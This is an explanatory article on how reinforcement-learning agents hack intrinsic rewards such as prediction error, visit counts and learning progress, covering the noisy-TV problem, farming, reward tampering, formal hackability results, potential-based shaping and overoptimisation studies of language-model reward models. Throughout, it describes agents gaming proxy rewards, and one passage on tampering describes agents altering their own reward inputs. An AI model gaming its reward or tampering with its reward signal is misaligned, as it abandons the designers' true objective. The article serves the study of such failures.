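# Reward hacking of intrinsic rewards in reinforcement learning: prediction error, novelty and parameter change

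## Intrinsic rewards and how they can be exploited

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward is usually extrinsic, meaning that the designer ties it to a task, as with the score in a video game. An intrinsic reward is computed by the agent from its own experience or learning, for example from how badly it predicted what happened next. Designers hope that an agent collecting intrinsic rewards will explore and learn, but sometimes it collects them without learning anything.

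The usual example is a TV in a maze. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes an agent that must find a valuable item in the maze and also earns reward for surprise. The agent has the TV's remote control, and each press switches to a random channel. The number of channels is limited, so after a while the agent has seen every show. It still cannot predict which show comes next, so every press still earns a reward, and the agent stays in front of the screen instead of searching for the item. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents in such a maze. The TV drastically slowed learning, but with long enough training some agents learned to reach the goal consistently.

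### States, policies and the combined reward

A state is the situation the agent is in at a given moment, and an action is what the agent does there. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The agent often sees only part of the state, through an observation such as the image on a screen. The return is the total reward over a run, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its full value. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

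This works well when rewards are frequent but badly when they are sparse, because an agent that never finds a reward has nothing to learn from. Savinov and Lillicrap compare the problem to looking for one cheese in a maze-like supermarket with no hint of whether you are getting closer. Burda and colleagues tested agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room and 0 otherwise. An agent that learned from this reward alone did not reach the goal in any trial. With an intrinsic reward added, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

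The standard way to add it is a weighted sum:

$$r = r_{ext} + \beta\, r_{int}$$

Here β is the weight on the intrinsic reward, also called an exploration bonus. On five Atari games with sparse rewards, Burda and colleagues set β to 0.01 without tuning it, and the game score improved in four.

However, the sum changes the problem. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a bonus that never fades can make the trained policy differ from the one that is best for the task. They want the bonus to go to zero once the agent understands its surroundings. Until then, the agent is partly optimising a proxy for what the designer wants. This makes reward hacking possible, where the agent scores higher on the proxy but does no better, or does worse, on the true objective.

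### Four families of intrinsic reward

*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compares 14 intrinsic rewards and groups the main ideas under violated expectations, learning progress and amount of learning. Rewards for novelty are a fourth group.

The simplest is the prediction-error reward. The agent keeps a model *f* that predicts the next observation from the current one and the action, and the reward is the squared error:

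$$r_{int} = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The function φ condenses an observation into a shorter list of numbers, called features. This reward is meant to measure how unfamiliar a situation is, but it measures the squared distance between the model's prediction and the best possible prediction, plus the variance of the outcome around that best prediction. More data can remove the first term (reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty) but not the second (irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty), which is all that remains on the random TV. Burda and colleagues add that the environment need not be truly random, because a model too weak to capture the dynamics, or a view that hides part of the state, leaves errors that look the same to the agent.

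Choosing features carefully helps in some cases. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, retell an example from Deepak Pathak and his co-authors, in which an agent fixates on leaves blowing in the wind. Pathak's group trained the features to predict the agent's own actions, so that anything unrelated to those actions, such as the leaves, would drop out. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this method fails on a TV that the agent itself can switch. The remote control ties the noise to an action, so the noise does not drop out.

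A novelty reward takes a different approach and counts visits:

$$r_{int} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}$$

N(x,a) is the number of times the agent has taken action *a* in state *x*. The bonus uses the square root of N because it is meant to measure how much the agent still does not know about that action, and the width of a confidence interval around an estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. But the bonus depends only on the count, which is a good proxy for what the agent has learned when states recur and the agent learns from each visit. If a TV has ten channels, the counts rise and the bonus shrinks, but if it shows static, every frame is a new picture, so each count stays low and the bonus stays near its maximum.

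Learning progress pays for the fall in error. If $e_n(A)$ is the agent's error on some event A before a new piece of information, and $e_{n+1}(A)$ the error after it, then

$$r_{int} = e_n(A) - e_{n+1}(A)$$

Of the four intrinsic rewards, the reduction in prediction error comes closest to rewarding improvement itself. On static, the error is high but does not fall, so the reward averages zero. However, the agent can only estimate its error from a few noisy samples, so the estimate fluctuates. If falls in error count as positive and rises as negative, these fluctuations cancel out. If the designer takes the absolute value of the change, they add up, and the agent is again rewarded for noise. Linke and colleagues warn that using the absolute value can also reward predictions for getting worse. They also found that rewarding improvement can give too little reward for useful learning. When the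 thing to predict keeps drifting, a learner may have to work constantly just to hold its error steady, and it earns little reward for doing so.

The last family pays for the amount of learning, that is, for how much the learner changed. The crudest version is weight change, where *w* stands for the learner's parameters:

$$r_{int} = \lVert w_t - w_{t-1} \rVert_1$$

Its more principled relative is Bayesian surprise. A Bayesian learner holds a probability distribution over the possible parameters θ, given the data D so far, and revises it after each observation *x*. The reward is the distance between the new belief and the old one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

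$$r_{int} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta \mid D, x)\,\Vert\,p(\theta \mid D)\big)$$

One intrinsic reward is parameter change, the distance an observation moves the parameters of the agent's model. Another is Bayesian surprise, the KL divergence of the agent's posterior beliefs from its prior beliefs. The average of Bayesian surprise over the observations the agent expects is the information gain. Designers intend both rewards to measure how much the agent learned from an observation, but the formulas measure only the size of the change, not whether it made the agent's model more accurate.

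Weight change and Bayesian surprise can nonetheless behave very differently on noise. Linke and colleagues use a simple learner that estimates an average and corrects itself after each sample by a step size α times the error δ, so its weight change is exactly α|δ|. If α is constant, weight change is proportional to the size of the prediction error and is just as vulnerable to the noisy TV. A Bayesian learner estimating the same average gives each new sample less influence than the one before, so its surprise falls roughly as 1/n after n samples, even though the samples remain as noisy as ever. Linke and colleagues get a similar effect without Bayesian inference by using "introspective learners", which shrink their own step size when no progress is possible. Bayesian inference also takes a lot of computation with a neural network. Tinker and colleagues note that one such method, run on a whole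 batch of experience, yields a single curiosity value for the batch, which cannot be traced to particular observations.

### From prediction error to pseudo-counts

Almost all of these ideas, and the main objection to the first of them, go back to Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed rewarding a controller whenever its model of the world was wrong. As the model improved, the reward would disappear and the controller would move on, which is the "boredom" in the title.

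Schmidhuber identified the flaw himself in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). In a partly random world, the controller will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable and keep receiving reward, even though the model cannot be expected to improve. He added a second module that learns how reliable the model's predictions are, and the controller is rewarded for changes in that reliability, on top of any external reward. In an artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. He tested only this one small world, but the measurement was good because he scored the model only on the deterministic reactions, against their true values, and the controller's reward played no part in the score.

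The same paper contains an early form of the amount-of-learning reward. Schmidhuber suggested that a module could learn to predict the average change in the model's output, or in its weights, and that the size of this prediction could be the controller's reward. On pure noise, the updates point in different directions and average out to roughly zero, so this reward would fade. Weight change as Linke and colleagues define it takes the size of each update first, so updates in different directions don't cancel out.

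By 2007 the screen of noise had become a stock example. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes one agent facing a screen of unpredictable white noise and another sitting in the dark, where everything is predictable. Both situations are uninteresting, so neither agent should earn intrinsic reward. In robotics, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) used learning progress in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*. Their system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, steers a robot towards situations where its predictions are improving fastest. *The Playground Experiment*, by Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, reports that a physical robot running the system developed more complex activities over time without anyone scripting the sequence.

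Counting visits had better theory behind it than any of this. Strehl and Littman had proved in 2008 that an agent with a 1/√N bonus falls short of the best policy by only a bounded amount. The trouble was that in a video game the same screen almost never appears twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way around this with the pseudo-count. They train a density model, which assigns a probability to each screen. Let ρ be the probability of screen *x* just before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability the model would give it just afterwards. The pseudo-count is

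$$\hat{N}(x) = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

If the model tallies frequencies and has seen *x* in two of ten frames, then ρ is 2/10, ρ′ is 3/11, and the formula gives 2, the true count. The formula is more useful with a model that generalises, because a new screen that resembles familiar ones then gets a high count. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which most published agents scored close to zero, the resulting agent learned within 50 million frames to pass consistently through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

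Bellemare and colleagues also proved that, for a suitable class of density models, the information gain from a screen is never more than one over its pseudo-count. This bound links novelty to how much the model learns. But Kolter and Ng had shown in 2009 that no bonus that shrinks as fast as one over the visit count can guarantee near-optimal exploration. A reward for immediate information gain copes well with noise, but may in theory shrink too quickly.

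### Randomness, farming and tampering

The TV illustrates the first way an agent can earn intrinsic reward without improving, which is to find a source of unlearnable randomness that never stops producing prediction errors or new images. What counts as unlearnable depends on the learner. Savinov and Lillicrap describe an agent in a 3D maze that carried a laser-like gadget it did not need. When rewarded for prediction error, it kept firing at the walls instead of exploring, because the effect was predictable in principle but too hard for its model to predict. Researchers can study this problem with proofs, by working out what a perfect reward-maximiser would do near a random source. They can also run experiments in which they add the random source themselves, so they know it contains nothing to learn. On an ordinary task, nobody knows how much of the remaining error more training would remove.

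An agent farms a reward when it repeats an event in the world only to be rewarded again, for example by dropping a key and picking it up over and over. Farming needs no randomness. The event is real and the reward is computed correctly, but the repetition serves no purpose. Rewards based on visit counts give partial protection. If the Nth repetition of an action yields 1/√N, a hundred repetitions yield about 18.6 in total and ten thousand yield about 199. The total grows without limit, but each repetition yields less than the one before, and eventually an untried action yields more. If the designer clears the counts at the start of every episode, the reward for repetition returns to its full value each time. Intrinsic reward can rise in the same way whether the agent is crossing new rooms or repeatedly picking up the same key, so evidence on farming has to come from watching behaviour, in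 gridworlds and in games with no planted trap.

Tampering goes further, because the agent changes the reward function itself or the inputs it reads. Intrinsic rewards seem especially vulnerable to this because they are computed by a part of the agent that changes as it learns. An agent that could erase its visit counts would be rewarded again for rooms it had already visited, and one that could damage its predictor would keep earning reward for prediction error. The Atari and maze experiments above don't show whether agents would do this, because the agents' actions affect only the game. To test for tampering, researchers have to give the agent a way to alter the reward and check whether it learns to use it. Language models that train on their own confidence are a less clear-cut case, because the same weights produce both the answer and the reward, so ordinary training can change the reward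 without any separate act of tampering.

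## When a proxy reward can be hacked

For an agent with an exploration bonus, the combined reward is the proxy and the extrinsic reward is the true reward. Most theory about proxies assumes that both rewards stay fixed during training. An exploration bonus changes as the agent learns, so the theory only partly applies.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if the agent has two policies available, π and π′, for which

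$$J_{proxy}(\pi') > J_{proxy}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{true}(\pi') < J_{true}(\pi)$$

A proxy reward can be hacked if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such policies exist, the pair of rewards is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the proxy and the owner's reward are an unhackable pair, because a set of clean rooms with a higher proxy score is never worth less to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, the pair is hackable. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner would rather have the other two rooms clean.

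The example assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the first proxy fails too. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and is worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues consider the set of all stochastic policies, which pick actions at random with set probabilities. They prove that a pair of rewards is unhackable over this set only if one reward is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same return under it, or the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order.

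The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum. Each policy has a discounted visit count for every state and action, and its return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its reward. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of visit counts, and the return measures how far along that direction a policy lies. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, and stochastic policies allow small changes in every direction. Considering only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't prevent this, because both sets still allow such changes.

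For any true reward and almost any finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues show that there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. On a line, a non-trivial reward can only favor one direction or the other, so any two such rewards rank the policies in either the same order or the reverse order. The finite result is of little help to designers, because most deep learning agents adjust their action probabilities continuously, and because it shows only that some unhackable proxy exists, not that a particular bonus is one.

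*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the theorem to agents that plan with a learned model, where small errors can matter a lot. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the paper's formula implies that a model whose transition probabilities are off by at most 0.0001 can, in the worst case, reverse the ranking of two policies whose true returns differ by nearly 0.98.

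By the theorem, if an exploration bonus were a fixed function of state and action, some change of policy would raise the combined return and lower the task return, unless adding the bonus left the ranking of all policies unchanged. This would be true even of a sensible bonus in an environment without a noisy TV.

But the theorem does not show that training will find the bad policy, or that the loss would be large. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking. Their definition is also symmetric, so a pair counts as hackable even if the only misranked policy has a low proxy return and a high true return. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes might have a policy available that solves climate change, but it is very unlikely to find that policy. Working out how much an agent can lose, and at what bonus size, requires a calculation.

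### How large the bonus has to be

Suppose an episode ends when the agent reaches a goal worth 1, which is 20 steps away, and the discount factor is 0.99. The goal is worth 0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.82 now. Next to the agent is a source that pays a bonus of *b* per step for as long as the agent stays, and the walk to the goal pays no bonus. Staying forever is worth

$$b + 0.99\,b + 0.99^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-0.99} = 100\,b$$

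So staying at the source is worth more than walking to the goal once *b* exceeds about 0.008, less than a hundredth of the reward at the goal. Staying for a while and then walking can't beat the better of these two options, because its value is a weighted average of 100*b* and 0.82. The best policy is therefore either to leave at once or never to leave, and an agent that never leaves has a true return of zero.

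The threshold falls as the goal gets further away. At 200 steps, the goal's discounted value is 0.13, and a bonus of 0.0013 per step is enough to outweigh it. Designers add bonuses mainly to tasks with distant rewards, where a small bonus is most likely to outweigh the goal.

A count-based bonus of β/√N shrinks each time the agent repeats an observation. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonuses from repeating one observation forever add up to β(1 + 0.99/√2 + 0.99²/√3 + …), or about 16.4β.

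| What the source pays | Value of staying forever | Beats leaving at once if |
|---|---|---|
| *b* per step | 100*b* | *b* > 0.008 |
| β/√N, same observation every time | 16.4β | β > 0.05 |
| β/√N, new observation every time | 100β | β > 0.008 |

With a fading bonus, however, each step of delay reduces the agent's return from the goal by 1% of 0.82, or about 0.008, so the agent does best to stay until the bonus drops below that and then walk to the goal. With β = 0.05 it stays for 37 steps, which cuts its true return from 0.82 to 0.56. It repeats this delay in every episode if the designer resets the counts, but if the counts carry over, the bonus is already too small and the agent goes straight to the goal. The agent never leaves static, because the bonus there never fades.

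The size of the bonus also limits how much task return the agent can lose. If the bonus on each step lies between 0 and *b*, two policies can differ in total bonus by at most *b*/(1 − γ), which is 100*b* here. A change of policy that raises the combined return therefore can't lower the task return by more than that. The constant source reaches this limit, because at the threshold the agent gives up a goal worth 0.82 for a stream of bonuses worth 0.82. If the bonus shrinks towards zero, the largest possible loss does too, even though the pair of rewards remains hackable at every stage.

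### Potential-based shaping

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a kind of bonus that is safe at any size. The paper is about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards a goal. Shaping had already gone wrong in a case reported in 1998, which Klassen (2016) quotes in lecture slides on the paper. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

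Ng and colleagues' solution is to give each state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to pay the agent for changes in potential:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted shaping rewards over the first T steps of a run. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

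If the potential is bounded, the first term on the right vanishes as T grows. If the episode ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases, only −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the shaped reward and the true reward are equivalent. Klassen reaches the same result by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it.

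According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), when there is no discounting, a shaping reward can be tested by checking that it adds up to zero around any loop. The bicycle agent's reward failed this test because, when the agent rode in a circle, it earned reward on the way out and lost none on the way back. If the reward had been based on changes in a potential, the agent would have lost on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. For the same reason, an agent can't keep collecting such a reward by repeatedly dropping a key and picking it up.

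If the source in the calculation above had a potential of 1 and everything else had a potential of 0, the agent would receive a reward of 0.99 for reaching the source and lose 0.01 for each step it stayed there. If it stayed forever, the discounted losses would exactly cancel the initial reward.

Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, no added reward other than potential-based shaping is guaranteed to be safe. The guarantee covers the final policy, and the benefit is that the agent reaches it faster. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a shaped learner makes the same updates as an unshaped one that starts with different estimates of how good each action is. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess that the agent can correct through experience.

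Most intrinsic rewards are not potential-based. A potential depends only on the state, so the same step must always receive the same reward. A count-based bonus can give the same step a reward of 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. A prediction-error reward is never negative, so an agent that keeps returning to the same screen can collect reward on every loop.

Learning progress comes closer to potential form because it is a difference between two errors. Without discounting, its sum is the first error minus the last. But the error belongs to the learner rather than to the state of the world, so two policies that start in the same place can finish with different errors and collect different totals. The reward can therefore still make one policy look better than another, although the total cannot exceed the learner's initial error, which a noisy TV cannot change. Researchers have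 devised corrections that put other bonuses into potential form.

### What happens when agents optimise a fixed proxy

The theorems don't show how often trained agents hack a reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine flawed proxies in four simulations covering road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on the proxy and scored it on the true reward. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation.

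True reward fell in five of the nine cases, typically as larger networks earned more proxy reward. In four of those five, it fell suddenly as the agents' behaviour changed. In the traffic simulation, for instance, the designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Agents with large networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the highway traffic moved faster but the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

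Factors other than network size also lowered the true reward. On Riverraid, the proxy and true rewards both rose at first, but the true reward fell with longer training. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic simulation, and more testing for infections lowered it slightly in the pandemic simulation.

These results show that hacking can appear without warning as agents improve, but not how common it is, because Pan and colleagues built the proxies themselves. Four of the nine proxies did no harm. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also raised the game score.

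The hacking was harder to detect than to produce. Pan and colleagues tried to spot bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, each detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task.

Gao and colleagues studied the same problem in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so companies often train a reward model to predict them and then optimise the language model against its predictions. To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model, whose score counted as the truth, and optimised against a separate proxy model. As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and then fell, while the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened.

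They measured the amount of optimisation as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score follows the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(A - B \log d)$$

where A and B are constants that depend on the size of the proxy model and on how much data it learned from. The curve peaks at $d = e^{A/B-1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{A/B}$, which is about 2.7 times as far. In terms of KL divergence, if the formula holds that far, the whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the divergence that gave the best result.

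Gao and colleagues found a different effect of size from Pan and colleagues. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. So more capable agents do not always hack more. Gao and colleagues also tried a common safeguard, penalising the policy for moving away from the original. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

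*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same curve fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not derive a law for its effect.

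*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to explain with a theorem how the expected true reward changes as a proxy is optimized harder. As a single parameter θ increases the optimization pressure, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once. If so, a designer who can measure the true reward could stop at the peak. But the paper claims this for any bounded true reward, which looks too strong. Suppose the proxy scores are normally distributed with mean θ and fixed variance, and the true reward is the sine of the proxy score. The expected true reward is then proportional to sin θ, which rises and falls repeatedly as θ increases. It is safer to expect a single peak when the true reward itself rises and then falls as the proxy score increases.

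### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

An agent can hack a proxy that usually agrees with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true rewards over 30 runs of each agent. Agents hacked proxies that had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, and the correlation was negative in only one of the cases tested. Correlation depends on the situations the agent meets, and optimisation leads the agent into new ones. The correlation was lower for the trained agents than for the same agents early in training.

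Laidlaw and colleagues' *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' because it ignores cases where the proxy ranks policies wrongly but optimising it leaves the agent no worse off than the base policy.

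This makes it easier to prove that a proxy is safe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the definition to prove, under its assumptions, that the proxies it repairs are not hackable. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the agent against the worst true reward that still correlates with the proxy.

The definition suits a language model or a driver that is already competent, but it doesn't suit exploration. In the nine-room maze of Burda and colleagues, an agent without a bonus never reached the goal. If that agent is the base policy, its true reward is always zero, so the correlation between proxy and true reward is undefined. An agent that stays in front of a TV also earns zero. Because it does no worse than the base policy, its behaviour isn't hacking under this definition, though it is if hacking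 includes raising the proxy reward without doing better on the task.

### When the reward changes as the agent learns

The gold model in Gao et al. and the proxies in Pan et al. stayed fixed throughout. A fixed proxy keeps its mistakes for as long as the agent optimises it. Pan et al. cite an earlier example from Ibarz et al., in which Atari agents that optimised a frozen reward predictor eventually reached high predicted scores but low real ones.

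An agent that exploits a learnable error in an intrinsic reward also collects the data that corrects it. Fixed proxies are not corrected this way, so evidence from them overstates the danger of learnable errors. That evidence is a better guide to unlearnable errors, since a noisy TV keeps producing reward just as a flawed fixed reward does. The agent also has some influence over how fast its bonus fades, because it chooses what to observe. An agent that does well on the combined reward will tend to prefer sources whose bonuses last.

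Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to such a bonus only if you freeze it at some point in training, which makes it a fixed function of state and action. The theorem doesn't cover what happens as training continues, when the bonus changes and the agent may move on, as it does after 37 steps in the calculation above. Treating the agent's whole history as part of the state would make the bonus fixed again, but the number of possible histories grows without limit, and the theorem assumes a finite number of states.

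Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) apply the whole-history approach to potentials in *BAMDP Shaping*. Their potential φ(h) depends on everything the agent has experienced so far, and the bonus is again the discounted new potential minus the old one. They prove that if the potential never falls and has an upper limit, the bonus can eventually change the ranking of policies only slightly, because the potential has almost no room left to rise. The theorem does not specify when this happens, so the agent could waste a lot of time first.

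The theorem from Lidayan and colleagues requires the potential to have an upper limit. They count rewards for visits among the bonuses that naturally fit it. These rewards do fit if the potential is the number of different states visited in a finite world, which stops growing once the agent has seen them all. They don't fit if the potential is a running total of 1/√N bonuses, or the number of different observations on a screen of static, because neither has an upper limit.

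The idea was tested on a task with 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward. Agents that used the number of levers tried so far as the potential explored more and still settled on the right lever. Agents given a bonus for varied recent choices, which does not have the required form, kept switching between the right lever and others. They received more combined reward but less real reward than an agent that always pulled the right lever.

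In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, Lidayan and colleagues first rewarded the agent for the car's distance from the bottom. The agent learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it would end the episode and stop the rewards. When they instead used a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached so far as the potential, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner than it did without any bonus. Both tasks are small, however, and the researchers knew in advance what useful exploration would look like in each.

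## Proofs about agents that maximise intrinsic rewards exactly

Useful exploration is obvious in the lever and car tasks but not in most environments, so a general proof needs a definition of good exploration that doesn't depend on a task. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) propose one in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* They work out which policies maximise each intrinsic reward, then check whether those policies explore well by that definition.

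This approach leaves out training. If the best policy under some reward explores badly, better training brings the agent closer to that policy. A half-trained agent may still explore well because it hasn't found the best policy yet.

The paper is a preprint from October 2026. AI systems contributed throughout, including to the proofs, and wrote versions of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Viteri and colleagues point out that this check doesn't show that a formula matches the reward an earlier paper proposed. The main examples are small enough to check by hand.

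### Comparing what policies find out

Suppose an agent doesn't know which of several worlds it is in, where a world specifies how the environment responds to every sequence of actions. Following a policy produces a history of actions and observations. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if a single procedure can take A's history and generate a history with the same probability distribution as B's, whichever world the agent is in. The procedure can depend on both policies and use random numbers, but it can't depend on which world is the real one.

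For example, suppose one agent records the temperature and the air pressure every day, and another records only the temperature. You can turn the first record into the second by deleting the pressures, but you can't turn the second into the first. If the second agent also flips a coin every day and writes down the result, the first still explores better, because you can add coin flips to the first record yourself. Under this definition, watching noise adds nothing to what an agent has found out.

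The error in faking B from A is

$$\delta(A,B) = \inf_{G}\ \sup_{w}\ d_{TV}\big(G(A_w),\,B_w\big)$$

Here G is a method of faking, *w* is a world, and A<sub>w</sub> and B<sub>w</sub> are the probability distributions of the two histories in that world. The distance d<sub>TV</sub> is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, and inf and sup work like minimum and maximum. The error is therefore the best method's error in its worst world. There is no limit on how long A may collect data, but it must be able to make the error arbitrarily small for every finite stretch of B's history. If A can do this for B and B can't do it for A, then A strictly dominates B.

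The idea comes from the statisticians David Blackwell and Lucien Le Cam, who compared experiments in this way in the 1950s and 1960s. If someone makes a decision with a payoff between 0 and 1, using the faked history instead of the real one lowers their expected payoff by at most δ.

### A machine with an alarm and a display

Viteri and colleagues apply the definition to a machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. There is one world for each possible delay and one in which the alarm stays silent forever. The machine works as follows:

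1. At startup the agent chooses between two modes and can't change its choice later. In inspection mode, the screen shows whether the alarm will ever ring, along with a random colour. In play mode, it shows a random digit and a random colour, which have nothing to do with the alarm.
2. After that, display steps alternate with alarm steps. On a display step in play mode, the agent's button press sets the digit and a coin flip sets the colour. In inspection mode the display stays off.
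3. On an alarm step, the agent observes whether the alarm rings, whichever mode it chose.

The agent knows all these rules, so it has nothing to learn from the display.

An agent that inspects can fake the history of one that plays by copying the alarm observations and choosing the colours by coin flip. An agent that plays can't fake the history of one that inspects, because after a thousand silent alarm steps it can't tell a world where the alarm rings on the two-thousandth alarm step from one where it never rings. It must answer the same way in both worlds, so in one of them it will be wrong at least half the time. If a policy inspects with probability *s*, its error in faking the inspection result is (1 − *s*)/2, however long it watches. Always inspecting therefore strictly dominates every policy that sometimes plays.

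### Rewards that favour the display

The count-based reward in this example is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has already seen the same observation. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that inspects earns about 200, because a dark display and a silent alarm both register as 0 and it sees a 0 almost every time. An agent that plays and keeps pressing the same button sees three observations regularly and earns about 337. Viteri and colleagues prove that in any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that earns the highest total reward skips inspection. Over an infinite run, every policy earns an infinite total, so total reward no longer ranks them.

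For prediction error, they use a reward of −log<sub>2</sub> *q*, where *q* is the probability the agent gave to what it then observed. To calculate it, they suppose that the agent starts with a 1/2 probability that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings on the first alarm step, 1/8 on the second, and so on. The average rewards, in bits, are then:

| Step | Agent inspects | Agent plays |
|---|---|---|
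| Startup | 2 | 2 |
| Each display step | 0 | 1 |
| First alarm step | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.99 | about 3 | about 54 |

At startup, the agent gets no more reward for the answer about the alarm than for a meaningless random label, because it finds both equally hard to predict. The display then adds one bit of reward each time it lights up. The agent that skipped inspection gets more reward even from the alarm, because it knows less about when the alarm will ring.

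Playing is best for every discount factor between 0 and 1. The same holds if the reward is −*q*, which on average differs only by a constant from the squared error of the agent's forecast. The agent already has a perfect model of the display, so a better model would not remove the attraction.

An agent that maximises empowerment makes the same choice for a different reason. Alexander Klyubin and co-authors introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. It is the largest possible mutual information between a planned sequence of actions and the final observation, where mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Random colours add nothing to empowerment, but in play mode the agent can choose the digit on the display, which adds one bit. It earns an average of half a bit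 per step by playing and nothing by inspecting. The agent already knows exactly what its button does, but it has to keep the button working to keep earning the reward.

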